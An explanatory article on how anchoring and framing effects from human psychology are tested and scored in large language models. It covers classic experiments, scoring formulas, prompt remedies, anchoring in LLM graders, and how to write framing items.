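# Anchoring and framing effects in large language models: how to measure them and what finetuning does to them

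## Anchoring, framing and the models being tested

Anchoring and framing are two ways that the presentation of a question changes people's answers. In anchoring, a number that someone has just considered pulls their estimate of an unrelated quantity towards it. In framing, people make different choices or judgments when the same facts are worded differently, typically as gains in one version and as losses in the other. Psychologists first demonstrated both effects in people. Researchers now put the same kinds of question to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and compare models at different stages of training.

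### The two classic experiments

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The group that started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that started from 65 gave a median of 45. Anchors 55 points apart thus produced median estimates 20 points apart. The ratio of the second gap to the first is the anchoring index, which the next section covers. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

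The 1974 article does not mention that the wheel was rigged. Kahneman wrote in his later book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that it could stop only on 10 or 65, in a passage quoted in *The Irrationality of Price Anchoring* (2011). The rigging does not undermine the experiment, since even a fair wheel carries no information about the United Nations.

Both 25 and 45 are reasonable guesses on their own, but the groups' answers are inconsistent with each other, because both groups faced the same question with presumably much the same knowledge and differed only in an irrelevant number. People who use the same knowledge should reach roughly the same estimate, even when the instructions more or less tell them to start from different numbers.

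In the framing experiment, participants make a choice rather than an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and to pick one of two programmes against it. In the gain frame, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the first programme and 28% the second. Another 155 respondents read the loss frame, in which 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, and the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first programme and 78% the second.

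Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so the two versions offer the same pair of programmes. Each programme saves 200 people on average. A cautious person can reasonably prefer the sure option and a bolder person the gamble, but it is hard to justify switching from one to the other because the wording changed from "saved" to "die". If the two groups were alike, at least 50% of respondents (72% minus 22%) would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

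Such people break the rule that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) call this rule invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, and treat it as so basic to rational choice that theorists usually assume it without saying so. In their other example, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer after reading identical statistics, given to some as survival rates and to others as death rates. The share favouring radiation, which causes no immediate deaths, was 18% with the survival wording and 44% with the mortality wording. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

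### Kinds of framing, and mere sensitivity to wording

Researchers have used the word "framing" for several different things. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, blamed some of the mixed findings in the literature on this loose usage and distinguished three kinds of framing. In risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, the wording changes how willing people are to take a risk. Attribute framing describes a single property favourably or unfavourably, with no gamble involved. In an example from *Computational meaningfulness as the source of beneficial cognitive biases*, people rate ground beef as tastier and less greasy when the label reads 75% lean than when it reads 25% fat. Goal framing concerns persuasion, for instance whether a message emphasises the benefits of acting or the harms of not acting. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing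 effects* (Kühberger, 2023) found strong evidence for risky-choice framing, more limited but mostly positive evidence for attribute framing, and no consistent evidence for goal framing. The following sections cover risky-choice and attribute framing.

Risky-choice framing and attribute framing need different measurements, and finding one effect does not show that the other is present. For risky choices, testers compare how often people take the sure option in each frame. For attributes, they compare average ratings, as *Extending decision making competence to special populations* does on a scale from 1 to 6.

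Both kinds rest on the assumption that the two descriptions are equivalent. In much political "framing", they clearly aren't. Describing aid to the poor as a humanitarian act draws attention to different considerations than describing it as a budget item, and it isn't inconsistent to respond differently. The descriptions in the disease problem may not be equivalent either. As Kühberger points out, "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, whereas the gamble states both of its outcomes. When experimenters completed the sure option ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will die"), the effect disappeared. A speaker who reports how many were saved may also be hinting that the number is better than expected, and a listener who picks up the hint is not being irrational.

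Mismatched option descriptions explain some of the framing effect, but apparently not all of it. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports a test of 81 variants, built from nine descriptions in each frame, on samples of 906 and 521 people. The content of the descriptions accounted for much of the variation in people's choices, but a considerable framing effect remained when the descriptions were balanced. Kühberger concludes that the case for calling people irrational is weak. A measurement can set that question aside and rely on the narrower claim that the answer depends on which of two arithmetically equal descriptions is used. Mismatched descriptions can still inflate the measured effect.

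Anchoring has a similar borderline case, since it is sensible to move towards a figure that a knowledgeable friend mentions. The wheel was there to rule out this case. Many later experiments dropped the wheel and presented the anchor as another participant's answer, or gave no source for it, which makes them more like studies of how people take advice.

A language model's answers can also change with trivial changes to the prompt, such as a different order of options, a synonym or a line break. Anchoring and framing differ from this general sensitivity because they shift answers in a direction that can be predicted from the content of the prompt. Estimates should move towards the anchor, and choices should move towards the sure option in the gain frame and away from it in the loss frame. A model whose answers scatter whenever the wording changes is unreliable, but the scatter is not evidence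 of either bias.

The usual remedy is to compare a control prompt with a treatment prompt that differs only in containing the element expected to cause the bias. For framing, where every version has some frame, the two frames serve as the pair. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its tests from such pairs, but notes that behaviour alone cannot show whether a bias comes from stable features of a model's computation or from surface sensitivity to the prompt. A shift that keeps its direction across many differently worded pairs makes surface sensitivity a less likely explanation, but does not rule it out.

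### Why people show the effects

Tversky and Kahneman originally explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards a more sensible value and stop too early. In a later version, people stop at the first value that seems plausible, which lies on the anchor's side of the plausible range. The main rival explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. *Anchoring Revisited* illustrates it with the question of whether the average temperature in Germany is above or below 20°C. To answer, people test whether 20°C might be right, which makes them recall information that fits it. That information then comes to mind most easily when they make their own estimate.

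This dispute is not settled. Simmons and colleagues (2010) argued that the two accounts complement each other, while Strack, Bahnik and Mussweiler (2016) defended selective accessibility in *Anchoring*. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with a total of 898 people in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. If adjustment takes time, hurried people should stay closer to the anchor, but they did not. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current adjustment model and regard selective accessibility as already falsified by other work, though they still expect some form of adjustment to prove right. They also found that anchoring weakened or vanished when people answered on a visual scale or picked between two options instead of typing a number. The effect is therefore solid in its classic form but may depend on the answer format, which matters when a test for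 models replaces open estimates with multiple choice.

For risky-choice framing the leading explanation is prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. It holds that people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of it is worth less than the sure 200:

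v(200) > ⅓ · v(600)

Here v is the subjective value of an outcome. For losses, the same flattening makes the gamble more attractive, because 600 deaths feel less than 1.5 times as bad as 400.

Kühberger cites a later version of the theory in which value grows as the amount raised to the power 0.88. On that curve, the gamble is worth about 88% as much as the sure gain in the first frame and hurts about 95% as much as the sure loss in the second. These figures leave out the theory's other component, a distortion of the probabilities, which pushes in the same direction here. The theory also holds that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, but this doesn't affect the comparison within either frame of the disease problem, because the two options are either both gains or both losses.

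A language model may have none of these mechanisms. An anchoring or framing effect is a shift in answers, and researchers can measure that shift without assuming what causes it.

### What training does to a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A base model has learned only to predict the next token, from a very large body of text. It therefore continues a question as it would any other document, and the likely continuation may be an answer or a second question, as in an exam paper.

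All training after that stage is called post-training. The first step is usually instruction tuning, in which developers continue the training on examples of instructions paired with good responses, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. The examples vary a lot between developers. In *Instructed to Bias*, a study of biases related to anchoring and framing, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) note that the instruction data for Google's Flan-T5 consists of language-processing tasks, while OpenAI's, as far as they know, resembles conversations with an assistant. Because instruction tuning is not one fixed treatment, whether it causes a bias may depend on the examples used.

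Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments of responses rather than on example answers. People compare several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then makes highly rated responses more probable. Human preferences can therefore directly shape the model, including a preference for answers that merely sound right.

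In distillation, developers finetune a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, which can pass on habits as well as skills. Reasoning training, the newest of these stages, typically rewards a model for correct final answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. The model learns to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. That reasoning could help it identify an anchor as irrelevant or work out that 200 saved means 400 dead, but it could also produce arguments for the biased answer.

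### Two ways of reading an answer

Testers can read a model's answer from its probabilities or from its text. To use the probabilities, they give the model the prompt and check how likely it makes each possible answer as the continuation. The model generates no text, so this works even for a base model that would otherwise produce rambling text. Itzhak and colleagues used this method for their base models because, in early trials, these kept generating questions instead of answers.

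The raw probabilities can mislead, since a model may favour the words "Option A" whatever the question. A common correction divides by that habit:

score(answer) = P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | "Answer:")

A small decision in the analysis, such as whether to divide by a baseline probability, can reverse a model's apparent preference. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.06 after the full prompt and option B 0.04, so it appears to prefer A. If the bare word "Answer:" already yields 0.03 for A and 0.01 for B, dividing by these baselines gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 4, and the model appears to prefer B.

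The other method is to let the model write and then look for its choice in the text. This is closer to how people use models, and it suits reasoning models because their answers depend on reasoning they have to write first. Its drawbacks are refusals, unclear answers and a loss of detail. If the model always writes its most probable token (greedy decoding), a frame that raises the probability of the sure option from 0.55 to 0.95 doesn't change the answer, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 does. Sampling many answers from the model's probabilities recovers the detail but takes more computation. Open numerical estimates, as in the wheel experiment, have no short list of options to compare, so testers mostly read them from text.

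The choice of method affects what we can conclude about training. Itzhak and colleagues measured their base models from probabilities and their finetuned models mostly from generated text, so the training and the measurement method changed together. A base model may also score zero because it picks the last option on the list regardless of content. No frame can change its answer, so it looks perfectly consistent. Finetuning that teaches this model to use the content of the options could reveal a bias it had already learned in pretraining or create one from the new examples, and a before-and-after comparison would look the same in either case. The question is therefore whether finetuning strengthens anchoring and framing effects, weakens them, or only makes them visible.

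## Building and scoring an anchoring test

An anchoring test for a language model keeps the structure of the wheel experiment. The tester asks the same question in separate conversations, preceded by a low number, a high number or no number, and measures how far the answers move. The conversations must be separate because an earlier answer could itself act as an anchor. Some choices in building and scoring the test can produce or hide an effect on their own.

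### Choosing the question

A question is useful only if the model's answer can shift. If a model puts 99% of its probability on one number, a null result is little evidence of how it behaves when it is unsure. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, measured certainty as the highest probability that a model gave to any of nine candidate answers when there was no anchor. Greater certainty was associated with greater resistance to anchors. Closeness to the true answer made no detectable difference once they took certainty into account, so a confidently wrong model resisted about as well as a confidently right one. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) likewise starts from the observation that a model that has the right answer can still be swayed by an irrelevant number. It is therefore more important to check in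 advance how spread out the control answers are than whether they are correct.

Suitable factual questions are getting harder to find. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, screened each model on practice questions before the main experiment. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at both of its settings, answered too many of these correctly, so Jhang treated their anchoring results as descriptive only.

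Researchers have tried several ways around this. Owusu and Feldman drew 50 factual questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset, which collects anchored estimates from 96 studies of people. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, used 62 questions from an online game in which players predict share prices, temperatures or the number of votes a post will get. The events had already happened when the models were tested, so the results could in principle have been in their training data. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, avoid known answers by asking how much of a budget to allocate. Their test can show that an anchor changed the answer, but not whether it made the answer worse.

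The classic questions are a poor choice because a model has probably read about the wheel, the United Nations and the expected result. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) therefore used alternative questions and anchor pairs. For SynAnchors, the dataset from *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), people and a model refined each question until it elicited anchoring effectively. Such questions are useful for studying how the effect works, but they probably overstate how often anchoring occurs on ordinary questions.

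### Choosing the anchor

The cleanest anchor is a number that is plainly irrelevant to the question. Owusu and Feldman, who took their template from SynAnchors, placed a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 64" before asking how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, and used 79 in the high version of the prompt. The slot machine's number carries no information about Gandhi's age, so a consistent shift in the model's answers towards it is hard to justify.

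A leading question can also contain an anchor. In the test by Malberg and colleagues, the model plays a manager, for example one who has to set a budget for promoting a new telephone package on social media. The prompt asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" and then asks for an allocation from eleven options between 0% and 100%. This copies the higher-or-lower step of the wheel experiment, which makes the respondent consider the number before answering. The anchor is less clearly uninformative than in the slot machine test, because a manager might reasonably infer from the question that somebody considers 87% plausible, and nothing in the prompt rules that out.

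Finally, the number can come with a recommendation. Jhang presented the same figures once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as coming from a "reliable reference source", so a difference between the two results must come from what the prompt says about the figures' origin.

The tester also has to decide how far the anchors should be from the true value. Gandhi died at 78, so the high anchor of 79 is one year above the truth and the low anchor of 64 is fourteen years below it. Owusu and Feldman's candidate answers end at 79, which leaves a model that knows the right answer almost no room to move up. Jhang instead multiplied and divided the true value by 1.5. For a true value of 300, this gives anchors of 450 and 200, which are equally far from 300 in ratio but not in difference. This method only works for questions with a known, positive answer.

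### Writing the control

Owusu and Feldman's control prompt omits the slot-machine sentence. The treatment prompts therefore add both a number and an odd sentence that might affect the answer whatever number it contained. Comparing the low prompt with the high prompt avoids this problem, because they differ only in the digits. But the tester still needs the control, because that comparison cannot show which anchor shifted the answer.

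A stray number in the task description could anchor the control as well as the treatment. Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o fill the gaps in a fixed template with the details of each scenario, and they copied the same details into the control and the treatment. They told GPT-4o to include no numbers in the task description, and an automatic check found that 98.4% of the anchoring scenarios complied. With 200 scenarios and five variants of each, this gives 1,000 anchoring tests for every model.

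Lou and Sun's control prompts already contain a number. One question is about the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday at 1 p.m., and every version of the prompt includes last Sunday's temperature, 68°F. The treatments add another player's prediction, either 60°F or 76°F. The models relied heavily on the first hint. Excluding eight questions where that hint was of little use, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave virtually the same answer thirty times in a row in 78 of 108 control conditions. Lou and Sun argue that the models did more than copy the hint, because their answers varied widely when it had little to do with the question. Even so, the experiment measures how far a second number shifts a model's answer away from a first one, which may differ from how far an anchor shifts an estimate made from memory.

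### Fixed options or a free number

With fixed options, a tester can score answers from the model's probabilities. Owusu and Feldman scored nine candidate numbers for each question without showing the list to the model. Longer numbers may consist of more tokens, and multiplying more probabilities together makes the product smaller, so they averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each candidate:

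score(candidate) = (1/L) · [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token L)]

Here L is the number of tokens, and each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. They then exponentiated the nine scores and divided each result by the sum of all nine, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The distribution covers only the listed numbers, so if a model would have answered 50, its probability is still spread over values from 64 to 79. A finer or coarser list could also change the measured shift.

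Malberg and colleagues show the model the answer options, so the numbers from 0 to 100 appear in both the control and the treatment. The model reasons freely and picks an option, and a second call to the same model extracts the choice from its answer. The researchers reverse the order of the options in half of the tests because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

Asking for a free number is closer to most of the human experiments, but the answers need more cleaning. Lou and Sun found that GPT-4 sometimes refused to predict for lack of information, so they asked for an "educated guess" instead. They also had to convert times such as "2:00" into plain numbers. Of the 11 comparisons in which the answers moved against the anchors, 6 came from the seven questions about time. They suspect that the models are worse at predicting times, though the format may also have contributed.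 Free answers can also vary so widely that an average means little, which is a good reason to use medians. On one question with a useful first hint, the standard deviation of GPT-3.5's answers was over 14 million.

### Four ways to score the answers

The anchoring index compares the two anchored conditions with each other:

index = (median under high anchor − median under low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

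An index of 0 means that the answers did not follow the anchors, and an index of 1 means that they were as far apart as the anchors. The formula does not use the control. For the wheel experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36.

Owusu and Feldman use a normalised shift in expected value, which measures each anchor against the control. The expected value E is the average of the candidate numbers, each weighted by its probability:

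shift (high) = (E under high anchor − E in control) / E in control

shift (low) = (E in control − E under low anchor) / E in control

The order of subtraction differs so that a positive result always means movement towards the anchor.

Their main measure is total variation distance, which adds up how much probability changed at each candidate and ignores where it went:

distance = ½ · Σ |P(candidate | control) − P(candidate | anchor)|

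It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no candidate in common. The sum is halved because it counts twice any probability that moves from one candidate to another.

The score of Malberg and colleagues takes one control answer, a₁, and one treatment answer, a₂. Its general form compares how far each lies from a reference point, y₁ or y₂:

score = k · (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

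The factor k is 1 or −1, and the result lies between −1 and 1. With both reference points at zero, this becomes the simplified form that they use for most of their thirty biases:

score = k · (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Their appendix describes the anchoring test as a comparison of estimates with and without the anchor on the eleven-point percentage scale, but does not state which reference points or which sign they used. The natural choice is to make the anchor the reference point in both places and set k to 1. The score is then positive whenever the treatment answer is closer to the anchor than the control answer, whichever side the anchor is on. In the simplified form, k would have to change sign between high and low anchors, or a pull up to 87% and a pull down to 12% would cancel out across tests. A simulated model that picked options at random scored 0.00 on anchoring, which is reassuring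 but does not show which form they used, since both would give that result.

### One set of answers, four verdicts

Suppose a tester asks a model what percentage of a country's farmland is irrigated, with an anchor of 10 in one condition and 90 in the other. The model answers ten times in each condition, in multiples of ten. The table gives invented counts for each answer.

| Condition | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | Mean | Median |
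|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Low anchor (10) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| High anchor (90) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 59 | 60 |

The anchoring index is (60 − 50) / (90 − 10), or 0.13. The other measures have a separate value for each anchor. Malberg and colleagues collect a single answer per prompt, so the most frequent answer represents it here: 50 in the control, 50 under the low anchor and 60 under the high anchor.

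| Measure | Low anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised shift in expected value | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Total variation distance | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Malberg score, anchor as reference point | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Malberg score, simplified form | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The low anchor had the larger effect by total variation distance, but no effect by any other measure. It scattered the model's answers in both directions without moving them towards 10 on balance. This is instability, which the previous section distinguished from anchoring. Owusu and Feldman anticipate this problem and check the direction separately. Across their six models, the expected value moved towards the anchor in 82.5% of trials, and larger distances tended to go with larger shifts. They warn that the distance may partly reflect general instability where the direction was less consistent, as with low anchors in instruction-tuned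 models.

The anchoring index doesn't show how much each anchor moved the answers. Its value of 0.13 looks like a mild pull from both anchors, although all of the movement came from the high one. The index would also be zero if both anchors raised the answers by the same amount. The two versions of the Malberg score give different results for the same pair of answers, 50 and 60, because one divides by the distance to the anchor and the other by the larger answer.

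### Equal shifts with unequal scores

The choice of denominator causes more problems when models start from different answers. In each row below, an anchor of 90 raises the answer by ten points.

| Control answer → anchored answer | Normalised shift | Malberg, simplified | Malberg, anchor as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 40 → 50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70 → 80 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

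The first two scores fall as the starting point rises, while the third increases. None of them is wrong, since one can argue that moving from 10 to 20 is a bigger change than moving from 70 to 80, or that covering half of the remaining distance to the anchor is a bigger change than covering an eighth of it. But the scores can mislead when used to compare two models. If finetuning changes a model's unanchored answer from 10 to 40 and the anchor still raises the answer by ten points, the simplified score drops from 0.50 to 0.20, and the model appears to have become less biased.

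The simplified form also scores equal movements up and down differently. A move from 50% to 60% scores 0.17 in size, while a move from 50% to 40% scores 0.20. If the control answer is 0%, any increase gets the maximum score of 1, whether the model moves to 10% or to 100%.

The anchoring index depends on the size of the shift and the gap between the anchors, not on where the shift starts. Ten points of movement give an index of 0.13 with anchors of 10 and 90, but 0.50 with anchors of 40 and 60, so two indices are comparable only if the anchors were similarly far apart. For quantities of very different sizes, Jhang replaces all four numbers in the index with their logarithms. The index then measures proportional movement, so the index for a mountain's height can be averaged with the index for a city's population.

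Reporting the unanchored answers and the raw shift alongside any ratio takes little extra work and lets readers check whether scores differ only because the unanchored answers differ.

### When following the number is reasonable

A high score shows that the number had influence. Whether that influence is a mistake depends on what the number was worth. Suppose a person's own estimate has an error variance of s², a source's figure has an error variance of t², and the two errors are independent. The most accurate way to average them is

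revised estimate = (1 − w) · own estimate + w · source's figure, with w = s² / (s² + t²)

If the source's figure changes from a low value to a high one, the revised estimate moves by w times the gap, so the anchoring index equals w. The ideal index is 0.5 for someone who trusts the source as much as their own judgment. If the source is a slot machine, the ideal index is 0, because its number should get no weight.

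Lou and Sun report an average index of about 0.45 for GPT-4, against 0.61 for people on the same dataset. On its own, this isn't evidence of irrationality, because many of their anchors look like information. The two main types are facts, such as the lowest and highest price of Tesla shares on the previous Tuesday, and predictions by a named player, which Lou and Sun call expert opinions. On all twelve questions with predictions, the gap between GPT-4's answers was about 50% to 110% of the gap between the anchors. On 38 of the 42 questions with facts, it was below 50%. A model that gave weight to advice and largely discounted the previous week's extremes would produce roughly this pattern. But the prompts gave little reason to trust the players so much. On two of the twelve prediction questions, GPT-4's answers moved by exactly the difference between the predictions, as they would if it had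 simply adopted them.

Jhang's design separates influence from error more directly. Each of 50 questions appears without an anchor, with high and low random numbers, and with the same two numbers attributed to a reliable source. Jhang defines source selectivity as the index for sourced numbers minus the index for random numbers. A sensible respondent who does not know the answer should have an index near zero for the random numbers and clearly positive selectivity. Low selectivity is harder to interpret, because the "reliable" figures are all wrong by a factor of 1.5, and a respondent who knows the answer is right to ignore them.

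The models varied in how they reacted to the two descriptions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices for random numbers, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 0.039. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B scored 0.946. Jhang's scale is logarithmic and the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so this score means Qwen3-8B's estimates were typically more than twice as high under the high anchor as under the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was about 3%. Qwen3-8B's behaviour is hard to justify, since the prompt attributed the numbers to an unrelated random generator.

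According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues released in August 2026, also separates plausible from irrelevant anchors, and does so across several ways a number can enter a prompt. A benchmark that mixed the two kinds of anchor would penalize a model for taking good advice.

### Attempts to remove the effect with a prompt

Lou and Sun tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, collecting 30 answers to every prompt at a fairly high level of randomness. The first hint was useful in 54 questions, which gave 162 comparisons between a low and a high anchor across the three models. The answers moved against the anchors in only 11 of these, 9 of them from GPT-3.5. The two stronger models were anchored more consistently, probably because their answers were less noisy. In the other eight questions, the first hint was of little use (for example, a forum's subscriber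 count when the question was how many votes a post would get), and the answers varied too much to show a consistent effect. The many tiny p-values need some caution, because 30 nearly identical answers from one model are not 30 independent observations. The agreement in direction across dozens of questions is stronger evidence.

They then tested four prompt changes on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using the twelve questions with player predictions. The four prompts asked the model, respectively, to reason step by step, to state general principles before reasoning, to ignore the hint, and to review and correct its own answer. None of them reliably reduced the effect. With the instruction to ignore the hint, GPT-4o's response gap fell from 575 to 268 on a question whose anchors were 1,700 apart, but grew from 2.4 to 4.3 on one whose anchors were 4 apart. The instruction may have been less effective because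 it described the hint as coming from "a PTF expert" (PTF is the game) in the same sentence that told the model to ignore it.

A fifth prompt contained both anchors, and GPT-4 returned to near its unanchored answer on all eight questions where the anchors lay on either side of that answer. On one of these, it answered 68 without an anchor, about 76 or 61 with one anchor and step-by-step reasoning, and 68.5 with both anchors. On the remaining four questions, it stayed well away from its unanchored answer, for example at 10 instead of 6. The two anchors' effects seem to cancel out rather than disappear. Using this remedy deliberately requires knowing roughly where the right answer lies, and someone who knows that probably doesn't need the model's estimate.

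Jhang tested a remedy based on research showing that people can sometimes improve their accuracy by averaging several of their own guesses. The prompt asks for five estimates, each with a weight, and a program calculates their weighted average. For random anchors, the index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b. These are descriptive averages that were not formally tested. Jhang did run tests for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and detected neither a pull from random numbers nor a change under the new format. The remedy therefore failed as a general cure for anchoring, though it may be worth trying on a model as badly anchored as Qwen3-8B. A likely weakness is that the model writes all five estimates in a single response, so each can depend on the ones before it, whereas the human studies collect guesses at separate times.

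A lower anchoring score would not guarantee better answers either. A later experiment by Jhang provides related evidence, though it did not test anchoring. Four models answered probability problems on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. The share of responses that repeated a percentage from the prompt fell from 31% to below 1%, but the average error rose by almost 7 percentage points.

### Models that grade work after seeing an earlier score

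Companies increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models, for instance to decide whether a draft needs another revision. When a revised draft is graded, the previous grade can easily remain in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether that grade affects the next one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In the control condition, the models saw only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another condition, the prompt also stated that the text was a revision, although the texts never changed. The anchored condition added an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew this score at random from the range below 4, so it contained no information about the text's quality.

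For seven of the eight models, the average grade fell by more than the choice of texts could plausibly explain. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed by 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Llama-3.1-8B's grades hardly changed. Many of the texts were close to the threshold, where a small drop can turn an acceptance into a rejection. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate was 22 percentage points lower in the anchored condition, and GPT-4.1's was 14 points lower. In a real revision loop, an irrelevant number would therefore send acceptable work back for another round.

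The graders were not told that the scores were random. If a competent colleague had given a text 2 out of 5, it would be reasonable to give that score some weight. But people who run such loops usually treat each grade as an independent judgment, and a second grade influenced by the first is less informative than it appears.

This may also not be anchoring in the classic sense. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind some of the grades. Adding the block with the earlier score changed these probabilities markedly, but varying that score below 4 made little further difference. This pattern was clearest in GPT-4.1. The models may have responded mainly to being told that the text had failed before. An anchoring index computed from two failing scores, such as 1 and 3, would be close to zero even though both lower the grade, so detecting the effect requires a comparison with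 the control. The anchored prompt also contained an attempt number that the revision prompt did not, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the score.

The same researchers also found the problem in industrial data, where models assign categories instead of grades and human labels provide the right answer. When the prompt included an earlier wrong label, the models switched to it in about 10% of the cases they would otherwise have got right. Earlier labels also prevented 48% of the corrections the models would otherwise have made. In the grading task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the overall effect, although the researchers tested this with only one model on one task. The warning improved accuracy somewhat in the industrial data. If the earlier score serves no purpose, it is simpler to leave it out of the prompt.

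## Building and scoring a framing test

A framing test is easier to score than an anchoring test because most answers are choices, but its questions are harder to write. The gain and loss versions must express the same content in different words, and psychologists still argue about whether the disease problem meets that condition.

### Writing the versions

Models have probably read the disease problem and its result, so a new item is better. Suppose a flood threatens 500 crates in a museum's storeroom, and the staff can follow only one of two rescue plans.

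| Version | Sure plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | Staff save exactly 200 crates. | 40% chance that staff save all 500 crates, 60% chance that they save none. |
| Loss frame | Staff lose exactly 300 crates. | 40% chance that staff lose no crates, 60% chance that they lose all 500. |
| Neutral | Staff save exactly 200 crates and lose 300. | 40% chance that staff save all 500 crates and lose none, 60% chance that they save none and lose all 500. |

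The sure plan leaves 200 crates safe in every row, and the gamble saves 0.4 × 500 = 200 on average. The averages should be equal because a model that clearly favors one plan will choose it in both frames, leaving no framing effect to detect. The probabilities should also be moderate. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* reports that earlier work found smaller framing effects in people at extreme probabilities such as 1% or 99%.

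An attribute item describes one option in two ways and needs no gamble. One version reads "Of patients who have this operation, 90% survive the next five years", and the other reads "Of patients who have this operation, 10% die within the next five years". The model then rates, from 1 to 7, how strongly it would recommend the operation. Both versions must cover the same patients and period, and should use the same kind of number. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* cites evidence that framing effects on risk preferences change when percentages replace absolute numbers, so a test should not pair "90% survive" with "100 in 1,000 die".

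In the attribute item, anchoring alone could raise a numerical rating in the gain frame, because "90% survive" contains a larger number than "10% die". Adding items with low survival rates helps separate anchoring from framing. With "30% survive" and "70% die", anchoring would raise the rating in the loss frame, while framing should still lower it.

The tester puts each version to the model in a separate conversation, since a model given more than one can detect that they match. The tester lists the sure plan first in half of the conversations and second in the other half. With three versions and two orders, the museum item becomes six prompts, and the tester should run each several times.

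The neutral version shows which frame moved the answer. It is hard to write because a sentence that gives only the chance of success is still a gain frame. The best available solution is to state both how many crates are saved and how many are lost, ideally varying which comes first across conversations.

A tester can give a model both versions of an item in separate conversations and compare its answers directly, because the model has no memory of the first conversation during the second. This comparison is harder with people. Tversky and Kahneman gave the two versions of the disease problem to different people, so they could not observe whether any one person's choice changed with the wording. Researchers who show both versions to the same people have to keep them from comparing the two, for instance by putting word puzzles in between.

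### Is "200 saved" the same as "400 die"?

The two framings are arithmetically equivalent if 200 means exactly 200. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that many people don't read it that way. He describes an experiment in which participants chose between two plans for 600 people in a war zone, then said how they had understood the number in the sure option. 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most".

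A reader may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200 will be saved, and "400 will die" to mean at least 400 will die. The sure plan is then better in the gain frame than in the loss frame, and it makes sense to choose it only in the gain frame. In Mandel's experiment, the framing effect appeared only among people who read the number as a minimum.

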